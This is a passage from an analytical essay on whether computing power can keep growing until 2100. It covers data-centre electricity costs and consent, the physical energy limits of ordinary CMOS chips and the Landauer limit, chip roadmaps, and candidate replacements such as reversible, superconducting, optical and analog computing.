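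Even a complete ten-year pause might matter less by 2100 than its supporters or critics suppose. It would remove five of the 37 doublings expected at the pace of Moore's law, leaving 32 if growth then resumed at the same pace. The risk from AI would justify stopping growth for the whole century only if AI above some level can never be made safe, or if more computing power would by itself make it too easy for anyone to build dangerous AI.

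### Paying the people who lose

The companies could afford to pay for most of the ordinary harms. Texas homes use roughly 170 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they all paid the increase of 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour that Zhou and colleagues model, the total would be about $2.8 billion a year, or $70 million for each gigawatt of data centres. Filling a gigawatt data centre with H100s would cost more than $20 billion. Carbon would cost more than the higher electricity bills, but even at $200 a tonne, the 3 million tonnes emitted by generating a gigawatt of average American power for a year would come to about $600 million. Charges of this size would make developers choose cleaner power and better sites without ending the boom.

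Getting the right people to pay is harder. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases that their data centres cause. Bowring says they cannot keep this pledge under PJM's present rules, because data centres and households buy power in the same auction. He wants data centres to arrange their own power or buy it in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

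PJM still planned to hold its usual auction in December. Howland reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026) that state consumer advocates and the market monitor had asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. In July, advocates from five states had complained that federal regulators had not settled who should pay for grid upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

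Some remedies also leave most of the price increase in place or shift the burden to other people. In the Texas model, only 32% of the increase comes from transmission charges, so making data centres pay for every new power line would leave about two thirds of it. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres cuts the increase to 0.92 cents, but exposes people living nearby to the exhaust. Long contracts protect other customers only until they expire. Utilities build plants and lines to run for 40 or 50 years, so if demand from AI falls after a 15-year contract, other customers could be paying for another 25 years or more.

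Economists often call a project worthwhile if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Much more growth in computing power would probably pass that test. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay, and a household with a higher bill can reasonably object until they do. Illness is harder to compensate with money, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to compensate.

### Consent that lasts until 2100

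A town can agree to a data centre when it knows the size, the water supply and the price of power. Agreeing to exponential growth until 2100 is very different, because nobody can describe today what the added compute would be used for. At the Moore's-law rate, there would be 32 times as much compute after ten years and about a hundred billion times as much by 2100.

People can, however, consent for a few years at a time. New York's moratorium lasts at most a year, after which the state can decide again with better information. A 15-year power contract would need renewing about four times before 2100, and each time a new set of voters and customers could ask for better terms. Short-term consent works for noise, water use and electricity bills, because these problems mostly end when a data centre closes. It works badly for carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries, and it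 can't work for an AI system that people can no longer switch off.

People not yet born can't consent to either continued growth in computing power or a halt. They would inherit the cures and the wealth as well as the damage, and every generation makes such choices for the next when it builds a dam or borrows money. Their lack of consent is therefore a weak reason to stop growth altogether, but a much better reason to avoid steps they could not undo.

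## How far ordinary chips can still improve

The more today's chips can improve, the longer computing power can keep growing without a new kind of hardware. Nearly all processors are CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) chips, which pair two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, so that one switches on when the other switches off. Engineers can still reduce the energy these chips use per operation and fit more transistors into the same space. Reducing energy use matters more in the long run, because extra transistors are of little use if running them all overheats the chip.

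### Where a chip's energy goes

A transistor's gate stores electric charge. Switching the transistor fills the gate with charge or drains it, and the stored energy ends up as heat. The wires between transistors also store charge and lose it in the same way. Charging and discharging a gate or a wire once costs

E = C × V²

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. The remaining energy goes to leakage, the current that trickles through transistors that are supposed to be off.

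*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects rough estimates of the energy modern chips use, in femtojoules (10^-15 joules).

| What the chip does | Energy in femtojoules |
| --- | --- |
| Leaks through one transistor while another switches | 0.001 |
| Switches a logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| Performs one 16-bit operation | 150 |
| Sends one bit across the chip | 600 |
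| Sends one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Reads one bit from external memory | 5,000 |

Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, or about 700 femtojoules per operation. Only an estimated fifth of that energy goes to the arithmetic.

Wires take so much of the energy because they haven't benefited much from shrinking. The energy a transistor needs falls with the square of its dimensions, but a centimetre of wire holds about as much charge as it did in 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) explains that metal wires can be fast or densely packed but not both, because thin wires resist the current more. Designers therefore add repeaters, gates that only boost a fading signal. Markov reported that repeaters made up 50% to 80% of all gates in high-performance chips.

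Leakage once looked like the bigger threat. As chips shrank, it grew from about 0.01% to roughly 10% of the energy used for switching, and in the early 2000s the industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage would become the largest use of energy. Then manufacturers moved to FinFETs, transistors whose gate shuts the current off better because it wraps around three sides of the channel that carries it. The H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts with the older design. Based on one measurement that Ho and colleagues cite, FinFETs could reduce that to as little as a hundredth of a watt.

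### The Landauer limit

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, however well engineers build a switch. Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out this minimum in 1961, and it can be derived using a box that contains a single gas molecule. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half of the box and 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means ensuring that the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. A piston can do this by pushing in slowly from the right until only the left half remains.

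The molecule resists by bouncing off the piston. If x is the fraction of the box still open to it, the work needed is

W = ∫ (kT / x) dx, from x = 1/2 to x = 1, which equals kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all the work has gone into the surroundings as heat. At 300 degrees above absolute zero, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. Multiplying by ln 2, or 0.69, gives 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

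No mechanism for erasing a bit can beat this limit. Erasure halves the number of states the bit could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, and the second law requires the surroundings to gain at least that much entropy. Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012. It applies only to erasure, so machines that don't erase information could avoid it.

A working transistor needs far more energy than this, because heat makes charges jump at random. The chance that a charge jumps over an energy barrier of height E is about e^(-E/kT) on each attempt. With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, which is too high for the transistor to work as a reliable switch.

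Suppose instead that we allow an H100 one such error a year. Each of its 80 billion transistors has 1.8 billion chances a second to make one, which adds up to about 5 × 10^27 chances a year across the chip. Keeping the expected number of errors to one requires a barrier of about 64 kT, roughly 90 times the Landauer limit. Error correction would allow a lower barrier but would need extra transistors. Ho and colleagues expect reliability to require 10 to 100 times the minimum, and the other published estimates they found agree fairly well.

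### An estimate of the limit for CMOS

Ho and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule a CMOS chip could ever do. They added up the energy needed for one operation on 4-bit numbers, the shortest that AI developers now use widely.

**Transistors.** The energy per operation is the energy per switch times the number of switches. The estimate uses a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. The number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which takes 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors. The estimate rounds this down to 300 because designers can merge some of the parts. Typically only a tenth of transistors switch at any moment, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation.

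Real chips also need transistors to control the arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that purpose, that is ten times as many as the multiplication itself should need. The upper end of the range is therefore 3,000 switches. Together, the two ranges allow 3 × 10^14 to 10^18 operations per joule.

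**Wires.** Here the cost is capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage squared. Ho and colleagues assumed at least one wire for every switch, so the number again runs from 30 to 3,000. The other three ranges start close to today's values and extend to what seems physically possible:

- capacitance could fall tenfold at best, from about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre
- the wire for each transistor, about 240 nanometres long today, could shrink to between 12.5 and 190
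- voltage, now about 0.7, could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6

These ranges allow 2 × 10^13 to 10^19 operations per joule. (The paper prints a smaller upper figure, 1.3 × 10^18, which is what the ranges give if the voltage isn't squared. Its final estimate looks consistent with the correct formula.)

They left out leakage because, even in today's FinFETs, it uses little energy compared with everything else. That holds only while the voltage stays fairly high. Each 60-millivolt cut in the voltage that turns a transistor on lets at least ten times as much current leak through when it is off. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but Markov puts the practical minimum at around 200.

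Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the total for each set of values. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. They converted this to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. Allowing for the uncertainty, they put the remaining room for improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold.

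### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic separate and turn their switching energy into heat. It excludes light-based connections, analogue circuits, carbon nanotubes and circuits that recover their switching energy, so a breakthrough in any of these could exceed the limit without disproving the estimate.

A more worrying omission is the energy needed to fetch data. The model counts only wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit. At its central estimate, one operation uses 0.2 femtojoules, while reading a 4-bit number from external memory takes about 20,000 femtojoules today. Nvidia's Rubin chip does about 800 operations for each number it fetches when both memory and arithmetic run at full speed. If neither the energy per read nor the number of operations per fetch improved, memory would use over a hundred times as much energy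 as arithmetic, and the chip could never do more than about 4 × 10^13 operations per joule. Dettmers's argument about moving data therefore applies to energy too. To get near the CMOS limit, engineers will have to improve memory about as much as arithmetic.

Approaching the limit may also be expensive. Markov notes that circuits running close to the voltage at which transistors barely turn on can use as little as a hundredth of the energy, but they run more slowly. If chips run at a tenth of the speed, a buyer needs ten times as many to get the same total speed. Some of the 200-fold gain may therefore lower electricity bills but raise hardware costs.

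### How close the chips of 2026 are

Nvidia's Rubin chip does about 1.8 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule in training, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). The central estimate of the limit for CMOS, the technology used in ordinary chips, is about 260 times higher.

The estimate for Rubin leaves more room for improvement than the one for the H100 four years earlier because of how Ho and colleagues converted between number formats. They assumed that an operation's energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because a simple multiplier for 16-bit numbers needs 16 times as many gates as one for 4-bit numbers. On real chips, going from 16 bits to 4 has made arithmetic only about four times faster, partly because moving a number takes energy in proportion to its length. The comparison with Rubin is the better guide because it needs no conversion.

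Sharma's table lists Nvidia's previous chip, the B200, at 4 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is more than Rubin. That figure looks too high. At about a kilowatt, the B200 would have to do 4 × 10^16 operations per second, almost as many as Rubin's advertised peak of 5 × 10^16, yet Rubin trains models 3.5 times as fast. Since Rubin draws 1.8 to 2.3 times the power, it is 1.5 to 1.9 times as efficient as the B200. That gain took two years, so efficiency is doubling every two to three years.

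### When the room runs out

Koomey found in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that efficiency doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards, as shrinking transistors began to bring smaller gains. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs. At that pace, the 207-fold improvement on the H100 would take 21 years, from 2023 to about 2044. Starting from Rubin, it would end in about 2048.

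The Landauer limit is much further off, but how far depends on how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's estimate of the limit, 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, implies that each operation erases about 12 bits. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, chips would reach that level in about 2082.

The table starts from Rubin in 2026 and shows when efficiency would reach each limit at different rates.

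| Limit | Gain left | Doubling every 2 years | Every 2.7 years | Every 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMOS, one standard deviation low | 50-fold | 2037 | 2041 | 2049 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 260-fold | 2042 | 2048 | 2058 |
| CMOS, one standard deviation high | 1,300-fold | 2047 | 2054 | 2067 |
| Landauer limit, 12 bits erased per operation | 1.7 million-fold | 2067 | 2082 | 2109 |

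Estimates of when CMOS will reach its limit vary by thirty years, but all fall well before 2100. Even if the limit were a hundred times higher than Ho and colleagues estimated, a doubling every 2.7 years would reach it in about 2066, only 18 years later than their estimate implies. Because growth is exponential, large errors in the estimated limit change the date relatively little, so the conclusion that ordinary chips will reach their limit this century is much safer than any particular date.

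The Landauer date is less certain because nobody knows how many bits the circuits of the 2080s would have to erase. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the date would be about 2086 if a 4-bit operation erased only 4 bits, and about 2060 if it switched 3,000 transistors and each switch erased a bit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) gave a wide range for the same reason, predicting that computers would reach the limit within 15 to 60 years. The 15-year estimate assumed that every transistor in a processor erases a bit with each computation, and the 60-year estimate assumed that a 64-bit computation erases only 64 bits. Both assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years. With a doubling every 2.7 years, reaching the limit from the same starting point would take about 70% longer.

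Efficiency gains will probably slow well before chips reach the limit, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Growth at the old pace would then end earlier than these dates, even though chips would reach the limit later, if at all.

A 260-fold gain is eight doublings, but computing power would have to double 37 times by 2100 to keep growing at the pace of Moore's law. The other 29 doublings would have to come from more electricity or from other hardware.

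The efficiency limit also sets a minimum price for computing, because chips need electricity to run. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became ten times cheaper but no more efficient, electricity would make up half the cost. Even if chips at the CMOS limit were free, a dollar of electricity at the same rate would power only about 10^22 16-bit operations, a hundredth of Cotra's ceiling.

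*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a much more ambitious goal of making AI 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. At the recent pace, chips would contribute a factor of about 13 in that time. Under the paper's plan, the rest would come from better algorithms, analogue circuits and memory stacked directly on the arithmetic circuits, so the goal is compatible with the CMOS limit. The plan is a research programme, not a forecast.

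### What the roadmaps promise

The other way to improve chips is to fit more transistors on them. Chip makers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length, but no part of a "2-nanometre" chip measures 2 nanometres. Two real measurements determine how densely designers can pack logic. One is the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. The other is the height of the standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers use to build circuits.

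Imec, a Belgian research institute that works with most of the leading chip makers, published a roadmap in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives both measurements for each node. Multiplying them gives a standard measure of the area that logic takes up, and the table's last column shows how much more logic would fit in the same area than today.

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density, N2 = 1 |
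| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030 to 2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035 to 2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Density would grow 3.2-fold in twelve years, doubling about every seven years, compared with 64-fold under Moore's law. This is the industry's own plan, from an institute with an incentive to be optimistic, and it assumes that several difficult inventions reach production on schedule.

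The gate pitch barely changes after about 2030, so ordinary shrinking in two dimensions more or less ends then. If the channel gets too short, the gate can no longer shut off the current, and the metal contacts between neighbouring gates also need room. Insulating layers are already only a few atoms thick in places, and Markov points out that a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves.

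Forecasts of when flat (two-dimensional) shrinking will end have been moving later for years. The industry's last shared roadmap, in 2016, put the end at 2021. The next estimate was about 2024, from a white paper for the roadmap's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), as reported in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. The 2022 edition of the IRDS put it at around 2028, as Epoch AI noted. The date has moved partly because engineers found ways to keep shrinking, and partly because new generations are arriving late. Imec's earlier roadmap had A2, the node after A3, arriving in 2036, according to Bits&Chips, while the new one has it arriving in about 2041.

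Imec expects most of the later gains to come from building upwards. In about 2033, chip makers would start putting the n-type transistor of each pair on top of the p-type one, instead of side by side as they do today. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) reports that this made logic circuits 30% to 50% smaller in Intel's experiments. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* says the institute demonstrated a working stacked device in 2024, but it also reports concern in the industry about whether the design can be extended to later nodes.

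Around 2041, materials only a few atoms thick could replace silicon in the transistor's channel. A very thin channel keeps all the current close to the gate, so the gate can control it over a shorter length. Chip makers are also moving the power wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Only the change to the power wires is close to mass production. Wong, Koch and Chiang's impression from the industry's main device conference was that "massive research efforts yield small incremental gains" (*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, 2026).

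The roadmap's outlook for memory is more encouraging. Imec wants to use the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects a processor to its memory, to store data as well. It would hold 300 megabits per square millimetre by the A2 node, up from 40 today, and would deliver 200 times as much data per second at A2 as at the A14 node. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* forecasts that this will cut the energy needed to move a bit about tenfold. That could help AI chips more than denser logic will, because moving data uses the largest share of their energy.

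### Stacking, heat and cost

In 2021 the blogger Veedrac made a far more optimistic estimate of density. Epoch AI summarises it as a further 20- to 100-fold improvement, depending on whether designers can stack circuits without losing much space to wiring and power. The 20-fold figure is based on the industry's roadmap, which implied a billion transistors per square millimetre in 2028. Nvidia's chips had 50 million when Veedrac wrote.

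Chip makers have since made part of that improvement. If each of Rubin's two pieces of silicon is about as large as the H100, it has some 200 million transistors per square millimetre, four times as many as the chips Veedrac started from. By Veedrac's estimate, density could still increase 5- to 25-fold. The 3.2-fold gain in imec's roadmap would bring it to about 700 million per square millimetre in 2038, still less than the older roadmap implied for 2028. So the estimate may be right about what physics allows, but the industry may take much longer to get there.

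Stacking could go much further, since physics allows a chip with a hundred layers of logic. But every layer produces heat, and a chip can get rid of heat only through its surface unless coolant flows through the stack. An H100 already releases about 86 watts per square centimetre. A hundred such layers running at full speed would release about 8,600 watts per square centimetre, more than the surface of the Sun does.

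Engineers can cool chips better, for example by etching channels for liquid between the layers. They could also run each layer more slowly. Otherwise, a hundred layers would stay as cool as one does today only if each operation used a hundredth of the energy. This would take up most of the efficiency gain that ordinary chips have left, so the gains from density and efficiency don't simply multiply. Memory suits stacking much better, because only a small part of it is active at any moment.

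Stacking also lowers the cost per transistor less than shrinking once did. That cost fell until about 2012 and then levelled off, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025). When transistors shrank, a factory could print more of them with roughly the same number of steps. A second layer of logic needs its own printing, etching and wiring, so it can cost nearly as much as the first. It can also spoil the first layer. If each layer has a 90% chance of working, all ten layers in a stack work only 35% of the time, though manufacturers can avoid some of this waste by testing layers before joining them.

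Flash memory, the kind that stores photos on a phone, can be stacked cheaply because every layer is the same. Its makers lay down more than a hundred layers and then etch holes through many of them at once, so they don't have to print each layer separately. Logic circuits are far less regular, and nobody has yet found a similar shortcut for them. Without one, a ten-layer processor would cost about as much to make as ten separate chips, though its shorter wires would save some energy.

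## Kinds of hardware that could pass the limits of ordinary chips

To keep growing at the pace of Moore's law, computing power would have to double 37 times by 2100. Better energy efficiency in ordinary chips can probably supply about eight of those doublings. If computers' electricity use grows 3% a year, along with the economy, that adds three more. The other 26, a factor of nearly 70 million, would have to come from hardware that nobody sells yet.

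That would take eight new ideas if each made computers ten times as efficient, or three if each made them a thousand times as efficient. Each idea would also have to remove a different kind of waste, because the gains from two ideas that remove the same waste don't multiply.

Only about half of the 26 doublings can come from hardware that erases bits as it works. The Landauer limit allows roughly 6,500 times as many operations per joule as the estimated limit for ordinary chips, or nearly 13 doublings. To get the rest without using far more power, computers would have to stop erasing most of their information. Reversible computing is the main candidate.

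### Computing without erasing

A logical operation has to release a minimum amount of heat only if it loses information, according to Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had guessed that every operation must. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can work out its input from its output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one, so the information missing from the output must still exist. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

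A Toffoli gate can compute the AND of two bits without losing information. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Engineers can build any logic circuit from Toffoli gates.

Such a circuit fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would release the heat the circuit was meant to avoid. Charles Bennett of IBM found a way around this in 1973. The computer finishes its calculation, copies the answer and then runs every step backwards until the leftover bits are gone. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker retracing their steps. Running the calculation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and the computer needs memory to hold the leftover bits until they are cleared.

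Demaine and colleagues note that general methods for making any program reversible can square the memory it needs or make its running time grow exponentially. Methods designed for one task can do much better. They describe one that finds the shortest routes between every pair of places on a map. It takes about the same time and memory as an ordinary method but erases far fewer bits, roughly a thousandth as many on a map with 1,000 places.

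That method resembles multiplying grids of numbers, which is most of what AI models do. Adding a product to a running total is reversible if rounding discards no digits, because the computer can subtract the product again. AI may therefore suit reversible computing better than most software does.

### Getting the energy back

Reversible logic could save energy long before chips get near the Landauer limit. Transistors still use at least tens of thousands of times more energy per switch than the limit, and erasing a bit in a real circuit also uses much more. Frank, in *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, writes that ordinary logic loses roughly all the energy of the signal that represents the bit. To recover that energy, the circuit must lead the charge back out along a conducting path. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, explains that no such path exists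 unless the circuit un-computes the bit.

The circuit also has to move the charge gently. An ordinary chip connects an empty gate to the full supply voltage at once, and half the energy supplied turns into heat in the transistor's resistance. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually, so that the supply is never far above the gate it is filling. If the rise takes a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat lost is

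I² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance, C the capacitance and V the final voltage. As *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) shows, this is 2RC/t times the usual loss of ½CV². RC is roughly the time the gate takes to respond. A rise that lasts 20 times as long loses a tenth of the usual energy, and one that lasts 200 times as long loses a hundredth. The voltage then falls just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the supply.

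Leakage limits how much energy a chip can save by running slower, because its transistors leak for longer during each operation. Suppose leakage at full speed uses a hundredth as much energy as switching. At a tenth of the speed, switching loses a tenth as much energy per operation but leakage loses ten times as much, so the total falls to about a fifth of its full-speed value. Slowing the chip further would raise the total.

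AI can make up for the slowness of reversible chips by using more of them, since it already splits its work among many processors. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that this still saves energy. At half speed, a reversible chip uses half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power, so two such chips do the original amount of work with half the electricity.

At today's prices this would cost far more than it saved. For every H100 in use, a buyer would spend about $30,000 on a second one to save half of the first one's five-year electricity bill of about $3,000. Doubling the number of chips saves money only if a chip costs less than half as much as the electricity the first chip would use on its own. Cooler chips could sit closer together, which would save some space and wiring, but chips would still have to become far cheaper.

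The power supply is another obstacle, because a reversible chip takes in about as much power as an ordinary one and saves only the energy that the supply recovers and reuses. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, most of which store the returned energy in ordinary coils outside the chip. FirstPrinciples mentions theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. To reach that figure, the supply would have to recover 99.975% of the energy on every cycle. It is still unknown whether any device can store enough energy to handle the flow a billion times a second.

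### Vaire's test chip

The best evidence that the whole scheme works comes from Ice River, the first test chip from Vaire Computing, a London company where Michael Frank now works. The chip stores energy on the chip itself in a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

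According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times report, a conventional driver used 1.77 times as much energy as the resonator to charge the chip's plain bank of capacitors, and 1.41 times as much to run its adder. The adder result matches the 30% saving. Before the chip arrived, Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations had predicted a factor of two.

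A factor of 1.41 is half a doubling, or one year of growth at Moore's-law pace. It is also relative to an ordinary circuit of the same kind, and Ice River's 22-nanometre manufacturing process is several generations behind Nvidia's. The chip ran at 500 million cycles a second, and its logic was little more than adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a line.

Vaire designed a second chip to be competitive in speed, power and size, and hoped to have a commercial product by 2027 or 2028. That now looks optimistic, because in April 2026 Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proofs of concept. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Even if that is true, Vaire may still have a long way to go. Frank was already working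 on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s.

Existing factories can make reversible chips from ordinary transistors, which is a big practical advantage. Vaire also plans to hide the reversible logic behind a conventional interface, so programmers wouldn't have to rewrite their software.

### Superconducting circuits

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Circuits made from them can store a bit as a tiny whirlpool of current, which takes very little energy to flip. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes such a bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows. Its claimed advantage over today's chips is a factor of a million, but it works at −269°C, about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the energy needed for cooling cancels much of that advantage.

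Pumping heat from a cold place to a warm one takes work. For each joule removed, even a perfect refrigerator needs

(T_room − T_cold) / T_cold

joules, which is 74 for a room at 300 degrees above absolute zero and a chip at 4. Real refrigerators need several times more. One with a quarter of the ideal efficiency would use about 300 joules for each joule of heat, and the millionfold advantage would shrink to about 3,400-fold. That would still be worth nearly 12 doublings if a whole computer could match a single memory bit.

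Cooling a chip doesn't get around the Landauer limit, however. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin releases 1/75 as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator raises total energy use to 75 times that of the chip alone, which cancels the saving exactly. Superconducting circuits could pass the limit only if they were also reversible. Markov mentioned experimental circuits that had done this by 2014, but judged that they apparently could not scale to large sizes.

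Superconducting switches in general are much larger than transistors, so a chip holds far fewer of them. Nobody has built superconducting memory with anywhere near the capacity of an AI chip's memory. If the data stays in memory outside the refrigerator, every cable that brings it in also lets in heat.

### Light

Optical computing avoids the energy that chips use to charge wires. An optical processor can represent numbers as the brightness of light beams. It multiplies by sending a beam through a component that dims it to a chosen fraction of its brightness, and adds by directing several beams onto one detector.

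Light is hard to store, so an optical computer has to get its numbers from electronic memory, and converting them into light before the multiplication and back afterward takes energy. Light beams pass through one another without any effect, which makes it hard to build logic in which one signal controls another. Optical components also can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light, so they take up far more room than transistors.

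In 2025, the American company Lightmatter described a complete optical processor that could run ordinary AI models. It did about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is roughly 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, a little over half the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, which came out three years earlier.

Light is more promising for carrying data between chips than for arithmetic. Markov cites an optical link that Intel demonstrated in 2013 as a replacement for the copper cables between neighbouring chips. Optical links don't improve the arithmetic itself, but they reduce the energy needed to move data, which is greater than the energy needed for arithmetic.

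### Arithmetic inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing removes much of that data movement by doing the arithmetic where the numbers are stored. Each memory cell holds a number as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies an input as a voltage, the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many cells flow into one wire, which adds them up. A grid of cells can therefore multiply a table of stored numbers by a list of inputs in one step.

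In 2023 IBM reported a research chip of this kind, with 35 million cells, that did up to 12 trillion operations per joule, more than four times as many as an H100 does in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's digital Rubin chip now does about 18 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, so the advantage has largely gone, though Rubin benefits from a much newer manufacturing process.

Noise is the main obstacle. To make an analog result accurate to one more bit, designers have to halve the noise. If they do this by averaging repeated readings, they need four times as many readings and four times the energy. Each extra bit of accuracy therefore takes more energy than it does on a digital chip. The stored values also drift, and the circuits that convert between analog and digital signals use some of the energy saved. The method suits running a finished model better than training one, because training constantly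 rewrites the stored values.

### Using noise to compute

Thermodynamic computing uses the randomness that other chips are designed to suppress. Designers connect its circuits so that thermal noise pushes them through many states, and they settle into some more often than others. Reading the state gives a random sample. Some AI methods, including image generators that gradually turn noise into a picture, need huge numbers of random samples, which digital chips have to calculate.

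Normal Computing has built a thermodynamic chip called CN101 with support from ARIA, a British government research agency. Investors including Samsung have put more than $85 million into the company, according to ARIA (2026). Its founder, Faris Sbahi, hopes that later chips will bring gains of several orders of magnitude in data centres, but his hope is weak evidence of how well they will work. The chips would also help only with problems that engineers can turn into sampling or similar tasks.

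Quantum computers have an even narrower use. They can hold many possible answers at once, but a measurement reveals only one of them. An algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out first, and mathematicians know how to do that only for problems with the right structure, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules. Markov notes that a quantum computer sorts a list no faster than an ordinary one. A quantum computer would therefore be valuable alongside ordinary chips but a poor replacement for them.

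### When data movement swallows the gain

Announcements about new hardware usually give the energy used by one operation, but users pay for the energy used by the whole calculation. Chen and colleagues report that computers now use more energy to move data than to compute with it. Even if arithmetic used no energy, computers would therefore be less than twice as efficient as they are now.

For an H100 the gain would be smaller still. Only about 150 of the 700 femtojoules it uses for each 16-bit operation go to the arithmetic. If an optical or superconducting circuit did the arithmetic with a thousandth of the energy, the total would fall to just over 550 femtojoules, making the chip only 1.27 times as efficient.

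Cutting the energy used by everything except the arithmetic to a tenth would help much more, bringing the total down to 205 femtojoules, a 3.4-fold gain. Doing both would bring it down to 55, nearly a 13-fold gain. Saving energy on arithmetic helps much only once moving data also takes little energy. For a computer to become 70 million times as efficient, every part that uses a noticeable share of the energy has to improve by roughly that factor, including the memory, the wires and the power supply.

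### From the laboratory to the factory

*The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) estimates from the history of the FinFET that a new kind of transistor takes about ten years to get from the laboratory into mainstream use. Shalf also expected any replacement for today's technology to need one to two decades of sustained research. If that research comes before the ten-year transition, it has to start 20 to 30 years before anyone needs the product.

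The table applies this to the central estimate of the limit for ordinary chips. Its three dates assume that the chips' efficiency doubles every 2, 2.7 or 4 years.

| Ordinary chips reach their limit | Replacement works in the laboratory by | Research starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2042 | 2032 | 2012 to 2022 |
| 2048 | 2038 | 2018 to 2028 |
| 2058 | 2048 | 2028 to 2038 |

If ordinary chips stall between 2042 and 2048, serious research has to be under way now, and researchers have 6 to 12 years to show that a replacement works. Research could start later if it overlapped with development, but progress will probably slow before chips reach the limit, which would bring the deadlines forward.

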